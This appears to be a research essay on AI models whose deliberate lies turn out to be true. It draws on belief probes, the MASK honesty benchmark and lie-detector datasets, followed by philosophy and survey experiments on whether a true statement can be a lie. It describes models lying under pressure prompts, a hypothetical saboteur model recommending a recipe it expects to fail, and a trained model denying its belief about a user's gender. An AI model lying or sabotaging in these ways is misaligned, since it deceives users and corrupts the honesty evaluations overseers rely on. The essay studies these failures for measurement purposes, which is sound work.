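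Interpreting a probe's output also requires knowing which claim it refers to. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probe detected the planted errors with an AUC above 0.98 in all five models, but it predicted whether the final answer would be wrong no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53). Qwen3-4B reached the correct final answer in 27.9% of the runs with a planted error. When the probe flagged an error in one of these runs, it was detecting the wrong earlier line, which the model may have worked around, so the flag is not evidence that the model disbelieved its final answer.

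### Taking back a correct answer

If a model believes something that contradicts its answer, that belief should affect what it does next. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked for this effect in retractions, where a model gives an answer and then immediately says it is wrong. They asked a model to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, supplied an answer such as "Hillary Clinton", and let the model continue writing. The model had generated all the wrong answers itself, and it could correctly answer separate questions that exposed each mistake, such as where Clinton was born.

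Yang and Jia trained a probe on ordinary trivia and science questions, with no examples of retraction. It was poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Measures of uncertainty, such as variation between sampled answers, barely beat chance at predicting retractions (AUC 0.505 to 0.533). The probe therefore seems to detect something closer to disbelief, which marks contradicted answers, than to doubt, which marks lucky guesses.

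Models sometimes retracted correct answers too. The published rates imply that Llama-3.1-70B retracted about 114 of 2,246 correct answers, or 5%, and that Llama-3.1-8B retracted about 17 of 601, assuming for the 8B model that half the test answers were correct. These retracted answers are among the most promising candidates for contradicted answers in any of the studies, because the model itself went back on them.

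The researchers also changed the model's belief directly. They subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, and used the difference to push the model towards belief or disbelief at the last token of an answer. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards disbelief, it retracted about 523 of the 601 correct answers. It retracted almost no answers, correct or wrong, when they pushed it towards belief.

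This is good evidence that the internal state the probe measures influences behaviour. It is weaker evidence that models produce contradicted answers on their own, because the researchers supplied some of the correct answers when the models had given too few. The two measures of belief also conflict. The model could confirm the relevant facts for every correct answer in the test when asked separately, so it believed the answer according to belief elicitation, even if the probe classified its internal state at that moment as false.

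### Correct actions with incorrect explanations

A model can succeed while giving a wrong explanation, and detecting this does not require a probe. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, a model tried to speed up programs by choosing compiler settings and explained why each change should help. Its changes worked 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measured effects only 41% of the time. So at least 31% of its changes worked without a matching explanation, although the match rate could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points.

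The model attributed one program's speedup to fewer cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but its miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so something else caused the improvement.

These successes are related to contradicted answers, but the model presumably expected its changes to work. It recommended them sincerely and was mistaken about why they worked, like the model that learned 350°F from a potato recipe. Its explanation may also not match what drove its choice.

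### When the probe is wrong

If a probe gives a correct answer a low score, the simplest explanation is that the probe is wrong. Probes can respond to several things besides belief.

A probe trained to detect whether conclusions follow from their premises may partly detect plausibility instead. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusions alone, so it could not check whether they followed. It still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Much of the full probe's success could therefore come from detecting which sentences sound odd. Such a probe could give a low score to a valid conclusion that sounds odd, even when the model correctly accepts it. Plausibility helped little when the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. In those cases, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them, so the full probe was also tracking logic.

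A probe may also be detecting how difficult the question is for the model. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used hidden states from before the model began its answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. A probe that relies on such a signal will give low scores to correct answers on hard questions.

A probe might even compute an answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that found the correct result with over 90% accuracy, including when the model's output was wrong. The probes may have read a result that the model had computed, or they may have extracted the numbers in the question and learned to do the arithmetic. In the latter case, if a probe made an arithmetic error on a question the model answered correctly, the model would appear to disbelieve its own answer.

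Ordinary probes also classify every statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a probe with a third category, "neither", for statements without a definite truth value. A similar category would be useful for guesses, because without one a probe will mark some lucky guesses as false, and a tester will mistake them for answers that the model's internal state contradicts.

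The most serious problem is that a probe may learn a pattern that holds only in its training data. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Across 11 models, the probes separated correct from incorrect answers with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Answer length explained almost none of this separation, and in a separate check a probe scored 0.926 on paraphrases it had not seen. In the four models where they compared methods, asking the model whether an answer was true gave AUCs of only 0.44 to 0.64.

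But the same kind of probe averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other collections of questions. On a fourth, HaluEval, it scored 0.18 to 0.47, which is worse than chance. At 0.18 it ranks a wrong answer above a correct one 82% of the time, so a tester who trusted it would conclude that the model's internal state contradicted many of its answers. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the models' hidden states did contain usable information about that collection, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the one the first probe used.

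The TruthfulQA probes may have learned partly to recognise popular myths, which would raise their scores on that test but make them less reliable elsewhere. Cho and colleagues did not establish what the direction represents. In the instruction-tuned models, training probes on several datasets raised their scores on new datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91, so a probe with varied training deserves more trust. But these tests used answers that the researchers supplied rather than answers the models wrote.

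### What would show a contrary belief

A tester could start with a model whose belief is already known. Slocum and colleagues tested probes on models that they had trained to accept false claims. After this training, the probes often classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. If a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F wrote "bake at 350" out of habit, the tester would have independent grounds for thinking that it disbelieved its own correct answer.

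The internal state should also favour a particular alternative. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A low score for 350°F could reflect general doubt about baking temperatures, whereas a high score for 450°F and low scores for 325°F and 375°F would point to a definite belief.

The tester should then remove whatever might have produced the correct answer by habit. If the probe is right, the model should choose 450°F in a task like the smart-oven code, where the stock phrase doesn't fit. It should also tend to retract or correct "350" when it continues writing, and pushing it towards belief, as in Yang and Jia's experiments, should stop these retractions and corrections. If the model instead gives 350°F however the question is worded and uses it in every program it writes, the probe is probably wrong.

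## Lies that turn out to be true

The saboteur in the cake example is trying to mislead, because it expects 350°F to ruin the cake, unlike a model that writes "bake at 350" out of habit.

A failed lie occurs when a model has a false belief, decides to assert something else, and that assertion turns out to be true. On a yes-or-no question, a lie based on a false belief is always true. A model that wrongly believes the answer is no, for example, can lie only by saying yes, which is correct. When there are more possible answers, the model must also happen to pick the true one from those it believes false.

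### How often a lie is true

Let a be the share of questions on which the model's belief is correct, and assume for now that it has a belief about every question. A lie about a yes-or-no question is true whenever the belief is wrong, so

P(true | lie) = 1 − a.

With m options, a liar whose belief is wrong has m − 1 other answers to choose from, and one of them is correct. If it chooses evenly,

P(true | lie) = (1 − a)/(m − 1).

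For a model that is right about 70% of questions, 30% of lies on yes-or-no questions would be true, and 10% on four-option questions.

Liars have reason not to choose evenly among the answers they believe are false. A lie works best if it is plausible, and when a liar is mistaken about the truth, the true answer is often the most plausible one they reject. The saboteur had hundreds of temperatures to choose from, so by the formula it should almost never have picked the right one. But the right temperature, 350°F, is also the one a user is least likely to question. The formula therefore probably underestimates how often a persuasive liar tells the truth by accident.

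Now suppose that the model lies on a share L of yes-or-no questions, and that it is equally likely to lie whether its belief is right or wrong. Its accuracy is

A = a(1 − L) + (1 − a)L.

The first term is its sincere truths and the second is its failed lies. For a model that lies 40% of the time, this gives:

| Beliefs that are correct (a) | Accuracy at L = 0.4 | Change from always being honest | Share of true statements that are lies |
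|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | −36 points | 3% |
| 70% | 54% | −16 points | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | none | 40% |
| 30% | 46% | +16 points | 61% |

The two best-informed models differ by 25 points in what they know but by only 5 points in what they say. Rearranging the formula shows why:

A = a − (2a − 1)L.

On two-option questions, a lie about a correct belief loses a right answer and a lie about a wrong belief gains one. If a fraction a of the model's beliefs are correct, each lie lowers the number of right answers by 2a − 1 on average. Lying therefore affects the score least when the model is poorly informed. At a = 0.5 the gains and losses cancel, and below that lying raises the score. With m options, if the model picks its lie at random from those it believes are false, the average loss per lie is (ma − 1)/(m − 1), which reaches zero when the model's beliefs are no more accurate than random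 guesses.

A tester who had measured a with neutral questions could work backwards to the lie rate:

L = (a − A)/(2a − 1).

This works well for a knowledgeable model. An error of one point in A shifts the estimate of L by about 1.1 points when a = 0.95, but by 10 points when a = 0.55.

### When someone else chooses the lie

A liar usually wants the listener to accept a particular claim, which breaks the assumption that a model is equally likely to lie whether its belief is right or wrong. Suppose an employer wants a model to assert something false. The model has to lie if it knows the claim is false, but can assert it sincerely if it believes it. Every lie is then false, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions is a − L. With a = 0.7 and L = 0.4, accuracy is 30%, compared with 54% in the table.

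If the claim a model is pressured to make is true, the model has to lie only if it mistakenly disbelieves the claim, and every such lie is a failed one. Accuracy becomes a + L, so pressure to say what it disbelieves makes the model more accurate. Out-of-date beliefs could produce such cases. For example, a company might replace its chief executive after a model's training ends and use a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to tell the model to give customers the new name. If the model complies while still believing the name is wrong, it tells a failed lie, but if it treats the prompt as news, it has changed its mind and answers sincerely.

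A test of lying therefore finds many failed lies or almost none, depending on which claims its designers push models towards.

### How MASK measures lying

*The MASK Benchmark*, published in March 2025, pushes models towards falsehoods. Its 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, each concern a simple proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers test a model on each one in four steps:

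1. They give the model a pressure prompt, which human contributors wrote to make a false statement tempting. The setting might be a press statement or a grant proposal, where the output could mislead a real audience.
2. They ask about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions, to check that the model's other answers fit.
3. A second language model, the judge, converts each response into a value for the proposition. Non-committal phrases such as "some people say" get no value.
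4. Software compares the statement with the belief (S with B) to score honesty, and the belief with the ground truth (B with T) to score accuracy.

If the neutral answers conflict, or the model says it doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief" and do not count the response under pressure as a lie, so a lucky guess can't be counted as a failed lie. They record evasive replies separately. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so it counts evasions and missing beliefs the same as honest answers.

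This way of scoring can reward ignorance. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score in the original results, 86.9%, but it answered honestly in only 13.9% of cases. It lied in 13.1%, and in the remaining 73% it evaded the question or had no stable belief. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed a score that would leave out such cases. The researchers replied that they had tried dropping the examples without a belief, but were unsure whether it was fair to compare models on different sets of examples. When only honest answers and lies count, Llama-3.2-1B scores 51% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, which reverses their order.

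The table gives some of the 2025 results as percentages of all examples. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the largest possible share of failed lies.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Correct belief | Failed lies, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 82.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 78.6 | 21.4 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 13.1 |

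Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The second correlation weakened when the researchers excluded examples where the model held no belief, because larger models hold stable beliefs on more questions and so can lie about more of them.

### Later MASK results

Many newer models lie far less on this test. The top honesty score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, was 96.28% in October 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.13% with extended reasoning, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95.33%. Scale Labs notes that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses, and that unclear beliefs raise a model's score.

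Other 2026 results vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the coding model in its title and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 53.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, and up to 81.2% after adjustments to its internal activations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public test on 12 models that handle images and text, and found high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

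Newer models do not always score higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports a score of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, reports a lower rate than for any Claude model since Mythos Preview. When system prompts asked for it, Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Its chain of thought described these claims as false but low-harm. These were ordinary lies, since the model's beliefs were correct.

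### Looking for failed lies in MASK

In MASK's terms, a failed lie is an example where the model's statement differs from its belief but matches the truth (S ≠ B and S = T). *The MASK Benchmark* publishes one rate for lies and another for correct beliefs, but not how the two overlap, so it doesn't show how many lies failed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which extended the test to more models, also reports the two scores separately.

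The published rates limit how common failed lies can be. Every failed lie is a lie and requires a false belief, so the share of examples that are failed lies can't exceed P(lie) or 1 − accuracy, whichever is smaller. The last column of the table above shows this upper limit, and the lower limit is zero for every model. For GPT-4o, the upper limit is 21.4% of examples, or nearly half of its lies.

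The true share of failed lies is probably close to zero. They could have made up as much as 9.5% of examples (0.214 × 0.445) if every question had been yes-or-no and GPT-4o had lied equally often whether its beliefs were right or wrong. But the pressure prompts push towards claims that are widely known to be false. A model that already believes the false claim can give in to the pressure and stay honest. To tell a failed lie on a yes-or-no question, it would have to contradict both the prompt and its own belief. On numerical questions, a made-up figure would have to match the real one by chance. One type of prompt, 27% of the private set, supplies the relevant facts itself, so the model's belief presumably matches the ground truth, which makes a failed lie impossible. The designers also avoided prompts that might change a model's beliefs and, where possible, kept to years covered by its training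 data, which excludes most cases like the new chief executive.

Anyone could get the actual count by rerunning the 1,000 public examples with the open implementation in Inspect Evals' *MASK*. They would save the statement (S), belief (B) and truth (T) for each example, discard examples with an evasive statement or no belief, and count those where S differs from B but equals T. Dividing that count by the number of lies gives the share of lies that were true.

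Someone would then have to read the flagged examples, because failed lies are so rare that even a low rate of labelling errors could produce more false cases than real ones. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated verdict in 86.4% of cases. If the automated judge records a model's correct belief as a false one, a sincere true statement looks like a failed lie. An ordinary lie also looks like a failed lie if the answer key wrongly marks it as true.

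Errors in the answer key can also hide real failed lies. MASK took its ground truth from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the two models agreed, and from a person's search when they disagreed. The lead researchers then reviewed nearly every example. If a misconception common to both models had survived that review, a tested model that shared it would have been marked correct. If that model had then lied and happened to state the truth, its statement would have been marked false.

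### Test sets that leave failed lies out

Researchers who build lie detectors need examples labelled as lies or honest statements, and the usual labelling method removes failed lies altogether. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) assembled about 5,000 samples by asking a model each trivia question twice, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it believed the correct answer. They applied the same filter to the training data for two of their detectors.

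This filter sets a = 1, so the failed-lie rate, 1 − a, is zero. The labels become more reliable, but the remaining lies are all false and the honest answers are nearly all true. A detector could therefore score well by recognising false statements without detecting anything about belief.

Researchers could reverse the filter by keeping the questions that a model consistently answers wrongly, then prompting it to lie. On yes-or-no questions, every lie it told would be true. They could also use the altered models of Slocum and colleagues, which hold a known false belief about cakes.

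Some failed lies may get past the filter because of wrong answer keys. Cooney and colleagues examined a data set from Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of tests for lie detectors. In this data set, a model is labelled as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly in several harmless wordings but incorrectly when the question suggests a harmful purpose. They had another model check the answer keys for Llama-3.3-70B's responses, and it disputed 13% of the keys for samples labelled honest and 34% for samples labelled as lies.

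The checker may also have made mistakes. But where it was right, Llama had given the same wrong answer as the key in the harmless wordings, which suggests that Llama held a false belief. When Llama then switched to a different option under pressure, that option could have been true, but the data set would still count it as a false statement.

A stranger case comes from models that Cooney and colleagues trained to have a secret. One model assumes, without evidence, that every user is female. When a user asked whether it believed they were male or female, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny this. It replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The model took this to be false, but it was arguably true, because nothing the user had said revealed their gender. The model then added that it could not make assumptions about the user's gender,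 which was false on any reading.

### Whether the definitions count failed lies

*Did you lie?* uses two definitions of lying, and that denial is a lie under only one of them. The introduction adopts what it calls a common definition, under which a liar makes a false statement while believing it to be false. This excludes failed lies. One of the study's detectors is a language model that reads transcripts and judges whether the assistant lied, and its instructions include failed lies: "A statement can be a lie even if it happens to be true". The inconsistency makes no difference on the filtered trivia questions, where every lie is false, but it could matter for the secret-keeping models.

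| Source | Condition on the statement | Includes failed lies? |
|---|---|---|
| *The MASK Benchmark*, formal definition | differs from the belief, and the speaker intends the listener to accept it | yes |
| *Did you lie?*, introduction | is false, and the speaker believes it false | no |
| *Did you lie?*, instructions to the judge | the speaker believes it false | yes |
| *Telling FIBS*, "knowing falsehood" | the speaker believes it false | yes |

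The last term is misleading. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trains probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", defines them as statements the model believes to be false, and notes in a footnote that they can be objectively true. One of its grounds for attributing a belief is clear evidence earlier in the conversation, such as the output of a software tool. So if a faulty tool reports that a program failed its tests, and an agent says the program passed, the agent's statement is a knowing falsehood even if the program did pass. Another ground is training that instils the belief, which would cover the cake saboteur.

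Descriptions of MASK also blur the distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* itself sometimes describes lying as knowingly stating falsehoods, although its formula does not include the ground truth. *Lies We Can See* describes the honesty score as the share of prompts on which a model still answers "truthfully". *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) says it scored honesty by whether an answer under pressure matched the model's belief "or the ground truth". Read literally, that would count every failed lie as honest. But the study used the original MASK code, so this is probably loose wording rather than a different calculation.

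Whichever definition a tester adopts, evidence of the model's belief can be hard to find. *Did you lie?* instructs the judge to infer what the assistant believed from its reasoning, from inconsistencies between the reasoning and the answer, and from reasonable assumptions about what a model should know. If the saboteur's reasoning is visible, the judge can read that it expected 350°F to ruin the cake. If the reasoning is hidden, the judge has to rely on assumptions, most naturally that a capable model knows how to bake a cake. The judge would then probably rate the saboteur's answer as honest.

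## Whether a true statement can be a lie

Philosophers disagree about whether the cake saboteur lied, and the definitions in AI test sets differ on the same point. On the subjective view, a speaker lies by asserting something they believe is false, even if it is true. On the objective view, the statement must also be false. Many people on both sides also require an intent to deceive, which the saboteur had. The saboteur therefore lied on the subjective view, but on the objective view it tried to lie and failed.

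The subjective view is the older and more popular one. Augustine wrote around 395 that a person can say something true and still lie, because we should judge liars by what they think and not by how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* calls a standard dictionary definition, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", too narrow because it requires the statement to be false. The most widely accepted definition in philosophy does not require this.

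### Lying and luck

The philosopher James Mahon gives the usual reason for siding with Augustine, which is that it seems odd for lying to depend on luck. Two saboteurs might both believe that the right baking temperature is 450°F and want to ruin a cake. If one recommends 350°F and the other 250°F, only the second has lied on the objective view, because 350°F happens to be correct.

Marsili, in *Lying*, makes a similar point against a stricter theory, on which liars must know that what they say is false. Pinocchio sees Lucignolo steal an apple and says that Eugenio stole it. His twin Bucocchio has the same experiences and says the same thing, but he lives in a world where a demon deceives everyone's senses, so he doesn't know that his statement is false. Intuitively, both twins are lying. The case doesn't show that a lie can be true, since Eugenio may be innocent in both worlds.

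*Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?* (Szutta, 2024) adapts the case to fill that gap. Bucocchio remembers having 20 lire in his pocket and says he has 100. Half a second before he speaks, a more powerful demon puts 100 lire there. Szutta thinks Bucocchio has still lied, because lying is a moral term that mainly concerns what a person wills. An objectivist could accept the whole story and condemn Bucocchio just as strongly, but call what he did an attempted lie.

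Luck can also prevent a lie on the subjective view. If someone types a message they believe is false and the app crashes before sending it, they have asserted nothing, even if they think the message went through. Subjectivists therefore need the narrower claim that once a speaker has made an assertion, luck about its truth doesn't affect whether it is a lie.

One reason to accept the narrower claim is that people seem able to recognise a lie without checking the facts. Suppose an antiques dealer tells a customer that a sketch is by Lyonel Feininger, believing that it isn't. Most of us would say at once that the dealer lied. If the objective view were right, we should wait for an expert to examine the sketch before saying so.

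Wiegmann and Viebahn (2021), in *True lies and Moorean redundancy*, offer another reason. Misled by a broken weather app, Adam believes it is dry outside but tells Berta, "It is raining." It is in fact raining, so on the objective view he hasn't lied. If he had said, "It is raining and I believe that it is raining," the second half would have been false, and he would have lied. The extra words seem redundant, so it is strange that adding them could make his statement a lie. Wiegmann and Viebahn acknowledge that not everyone shares this intuition, and an objectivist can reply that the longer sentence makes a new claim, about Adam's mind. But the result would be awkward for anyone counting a chatbot's lies, because on the objective view a saboteur would have lied if it ended its recipe with "I'm confident this is right," but not if it left that sentence out.

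### Arguments for requiring falsity

In *On Lying*, Grimaltos and Rosell use the connection between lying and deception to argue for the objective view, that a lie must be false. To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false. A successful lie, one that the listener believes, seems to be a way of deceiving. But if a true statement can be a lie, a listener who believes it ends up with a true belief. So either some successful lies don't deceive anyone, or lies have to be false.

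The obvious objection is that the listener still acquires a false belief about the speaker. The saboteur's user is right about the oven but wrongly thinks the model believes 350°F is the right temperature. Grimaltos and Rosell answer that this misleads the listener, but that a lie deceives people about what the speaker actually says. They admit that this makes their argument less impressive. They also have no decisive reason to rule out successful lies that don't deceive, and argue only that such lies are counterintuitive, which puts the burden of proof on their opponents.

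Their own account makes that burden fairly easy to meet. They accept that a person can lie without being believed, so they already treat a lie as something like an attempt to deceive. Such an attempt can fail because the listener doubts the statement, and a subjectivist can add that it can also fail because the statement is true, even though the listener believes it.

Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, appeal to how people ordinarily talk about lying:

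- If we hear that a speaker lied about where Smith was, and that the audience believed him, we conclude that the audience was wrong about where Smith was.
- Someone accused of lying seems to clear their name by showing that what they said was true.
- "I am lying right now" sounds paradoxical, but it wouldn't be if lies could be true.

A subjectivist can explain the first two. Speakers are usually right about the things they lie about, so "he lied" is good evidence that his statement was false. Showing that a statement was true works as a defence because it suggests that the speaker believed it, and the defence would fail if the accuser had a diary entry where the speaker wrote the opposite. The third is harder to explain in this way, though the standard paradox in logic uses the sentence "this sentence is false", which doesn't mention lying.

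### What people say when asked

Many philosophers want a definition of lying to match ordinary usage, so both sides have turned to experiments. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay told 68 people a story about a girl named Katerina, who hasn't studied for an arithmetic test and tells her mother she is sick. Her mother takes her temperature, and to Katerina's surprise she really is ill. Fifty of the 68 (74%) said she had lied, 14 said she hadn't, and four couldn't say.

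Strichartz and Burton found a similar share, about 70%, when they showed puppet plays to 30 adults in 1990. Preschoolers and first graders instead judged almost entirely by whether the puppet's statement was true.

In *The Truth about Lying* (2015), Turri and Turri challenged this view. In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house but says she is at the grocery store, where the agents find and arrest her. When the researchers asked a yes-or-no question, 78.3% of participants judged that Jacob had lied or had not told the truth. But participants might have been answering from Jacob's point of view, or saying "yes" to condemn him.

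Turri and Turri gave a new group answer options that acknowledged Jacob's bad intention, whether or not they said he had lied. Among those who read that Jacob tried to mislead the agents but told the truth, 88% chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie". Perhaps these people thought that a failed lie was still a lie, just as a failed attempt is still an attempt. So a third group had to say whether Jacob's attempt had produced a real lie or whether he "only thinks he lied". Of the 40 people in this group, 36 (90%) chose "only thinks he lied".

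Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *Lying despite telling the truth*, suspected that the new options had changed the question. To a subjectivist, someone who asserts what they disbelieve can hardly fail to lie, so the word "failed" is puzzling. Participants might have taken it to mean that Jacob failed to say something false. The researchers therefore kept both pairs of options but added that his statement was true. In the revised options, Jacob either lied "although what he said turned out to be true" or failed to lie "because what he said turned out to be true". Of the participants, 72% answered that he lied when given the first pair, and 81% when given the second.

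The "tried but failed" format was also tested on a case with an obvious answer, in which Jacob makes a promise and later breaks it. Most participants chose the option that he "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he plainly did make one. This is good evidence that the format misleads people.

Simply asking participants whether a speaker lied may still be unsound, because they might answer from the speaker's point of view. Turri and Turri returned to this worry in 2021. In their story, Karen thinks her children swam in a neighbour's pool while he was away, and tells him that they didn't, which happens to be true. Participants could answer that Karen believed she had lied and really had, or that she believed she had lied but "did not actually lie"; 74% chose the second. Turri and Turri took this to show that perspective-taking had inflated the earlier figures.

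They measured the effect of truth in several other ways, using this story and similar ones. The table shows the number of judgments that the speaker was lying.

| Task | Statement false | Statement true |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as quickly as possible | 90% | 59% |
| Think for at least 30 seconds | 94% | 58% |
| Choose "lied" or "didn't lie" | 95% | 67% |
| Choose between the two "thinks she lied" options | 95% | 26% |
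| Describe the statement in one word | 58% | 20% |

The figure was lower for true statements in every task. The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because the story had just described the statement as "true" or "false", which gave participants a competing word. But the other rows are hard to dismiss, and people also took about a fifth of a second longer to judge true statements.

Turri and Turri suggest that lies may typically be false, just as birds typically fly. A true lie might then be an atypical lie, as a penguin is an atypical bird. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) put the objectivist case more firmly, writing that evidence from experiments and logic shows that falsity is essential to lying. They cite the puppet experiment, among others, in which a statement's truth mainly influenced the children's judgments.

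### Testing the perspective-taking explanation

Subjectivists replied in 2023 with three more experiments on the pool story. In the first, 300 people answered the plain question, half of them after reading an instruction to answer from their own perspective, using all the facts in the story. If perspective-taking had inflated the earlier figures, this instruction should have lowered the share of people who said Karen had lied. But the share was 73.3% among those who read it and 72.7% among the others.

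In the second experiment, participants also classified their own answers. Of the 266 who chose "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", 154 (58%) said their answer should count as "Karen did lie". They may have read the option as "she thought her statement was false, but it was actually true", which would explain the apparent contradiction. More than 90% of those who had answered the plain question classified their answers consistently.

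The third experiment removed the ambiguity by stating the reason in each answer option. Participants could answer that Karen lied "although what she said was factually true" or that she did not lie "because what she said was factually true". Of 150 participants, 123 (82%) answered that she lied.

The objectivist philosopher Jesper Kallestrup offered a different explanation that year, arguing that people confuse lying with trying to lie because the speaker can't tell the two apart. But the person whose messaging app crashes can't tell them apart either, and most of us easily see that the attempt failed in that case. In a later overview, *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn still treats the falsity requirement as a matter of debate.

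The experiments support the subjective view as an account of what most English-speaking adults mean by "lie". They also suggest that people apply the word less readily to true statements, and a sizeable minority refuse to call a true statement a lie at all. Turri and Turri caution that their results come only from English speakers in the United States.

### A robot at the hotel desk

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people judge machines in the same way. His 333 American participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that the manager isn't in the hotel. In one version the manager is in her office, and in the other she has just gone out on errands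 without Ken knowing.

When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that the human had lied, and the same share said that the robot had. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% that the robot had. This 11-point gap could be due to chance. However, participants were clearly less willing to attribute an intention to deceive to the robot in this version, although about three-quarters still did.

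Under 20% of participants thought that Ken had actually deceived the guest when his statement was true, compared with nearly everyone when it was false. Participants therefore seem to have agreed with Grimaltos and Rosell that causing a true belief isn't deception, but most still called the true statement a lie, a kind of lie that Grimaltos and Rosell find counterintuitive.

Kneer also asked participants to rate how much blame Ken deserved, on a scale from 1 to 7. They blamed him less when his statement was true, and they blamed the robot about as much as the human whether the statement was true or false. Kneer connects the lower ratings with moral luck, the tendency to judge people partly by how their actions turn out. A user whose cake bakes properly may forgive the model that tried to spoil it for the same reason. But the good cake is a poor reason to trust the next recipe, because the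 model is still disposed to sabotage it and may have better information next time.

Turri and Turri think people should disapprove of the dishonesty itself, which breaches trust whether or not the statement is true. Kneer worries that people who blame a machine for lying may be too lenient with whoever used it to deceive them.

His study used one story about an imaginary robot, and participants read exactly what Ken believed. A person judging a real chatbot would rarely have that information.

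### Counting a model's lies

The saboteur has the same false belief, makes the same attempt and gives the same recipe under either definition, but the choice of definition affects how many lies a tester reports. Suppose a model contradicts its own belief on 40 of every 100 yes-or-no questions, at the same rate whether the belief is right or wrong. On the subjective view, it tells 40 lies. On the objective view, only answers that contradict correct beliefs count, so it tells 40a lies, where a is the share of its beliefs that are correct. That is 38 lies if 95% of its beliefs are correct and 20 if half are.

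An objective count therefore favours ignorant models. If a developer corrected the second model's beliefs until 95% were right, its objective count would rise from 20 to 38 with no change in its willingness to lie. So the subjective count better measures how a model is disposed to behave. The objective count is closer to the number of false statements that reach users through lying, which matters more to someone estimating harm.

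The definitions also require different evidence. Turri and Turri point out that a brain scan might one day show that a suspect believes his associate is in Paris, but could never show whether the associate is there. They argue that if lies must be false, "lie detectors" are really dishonesty detectors. Likewise, a probe on a model's activations can at best show that a statement contradicts the model's belief.

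## Why answer-only grading counts these cases as successes

Most tests of language models gather no evidence about belief. A grader compares each answer with a key and counts the matches. For a test of n questions,

score = (1/n) Σ g(Sᵢ, Tᵢ), where g(S, T) = 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise.

Because the formula contains no B, the cake saboteur's "350°F" earns the same mark as a sincere "350°F", and so does the same answer produced by a guess or a stock phrase. A more elaborate g, such as one that gives half marks for a near miss, has the same limitation if it depends only on the statement and the ground truth.

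### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each has beliefs about 800 of them and guesses at random on the other 200. Model A's beliefs are correct on 640 questions and wrong on 160, but it lies on a quarter of each group. Model B's beliefs are correct on 520 questions, and it never lies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere truths | 480 | 520 |
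| Failed lies | 40 | 0 |
| Lucky guesses | 100 | 100 |
| **Correct answers** | **620** | **620** |
| Honest mistakes | 120 | 280 |
| Ordinary lies | 160 | 0 |
| Unlucky guesses | 100 | 100 |
| **Wrong answers** | **380** | **380** |

Both models score 62%. About 23% of Model A's correct answers are accidental truths, compared with 16% of Model B's.

A model that was right about all 800 questions but lied on 38% of them would also score 62%. A longer test would measure that score more precisely but wouldn't reveal the lies. Separate scores for each subject wouldn't reveal them either, because an honest model could believe every answer that a lying model gives.

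The difference matters to a developer who wants to improve the models. Model B needs better information. Model A would reach 74% if its answers matched its current beliefs. If it kept lying, correcting all its mistaken beliefs would bring it only to 70%. MASK can distinguish models like these because it measures their beliefs as well as their statements.

### Why guessing pays

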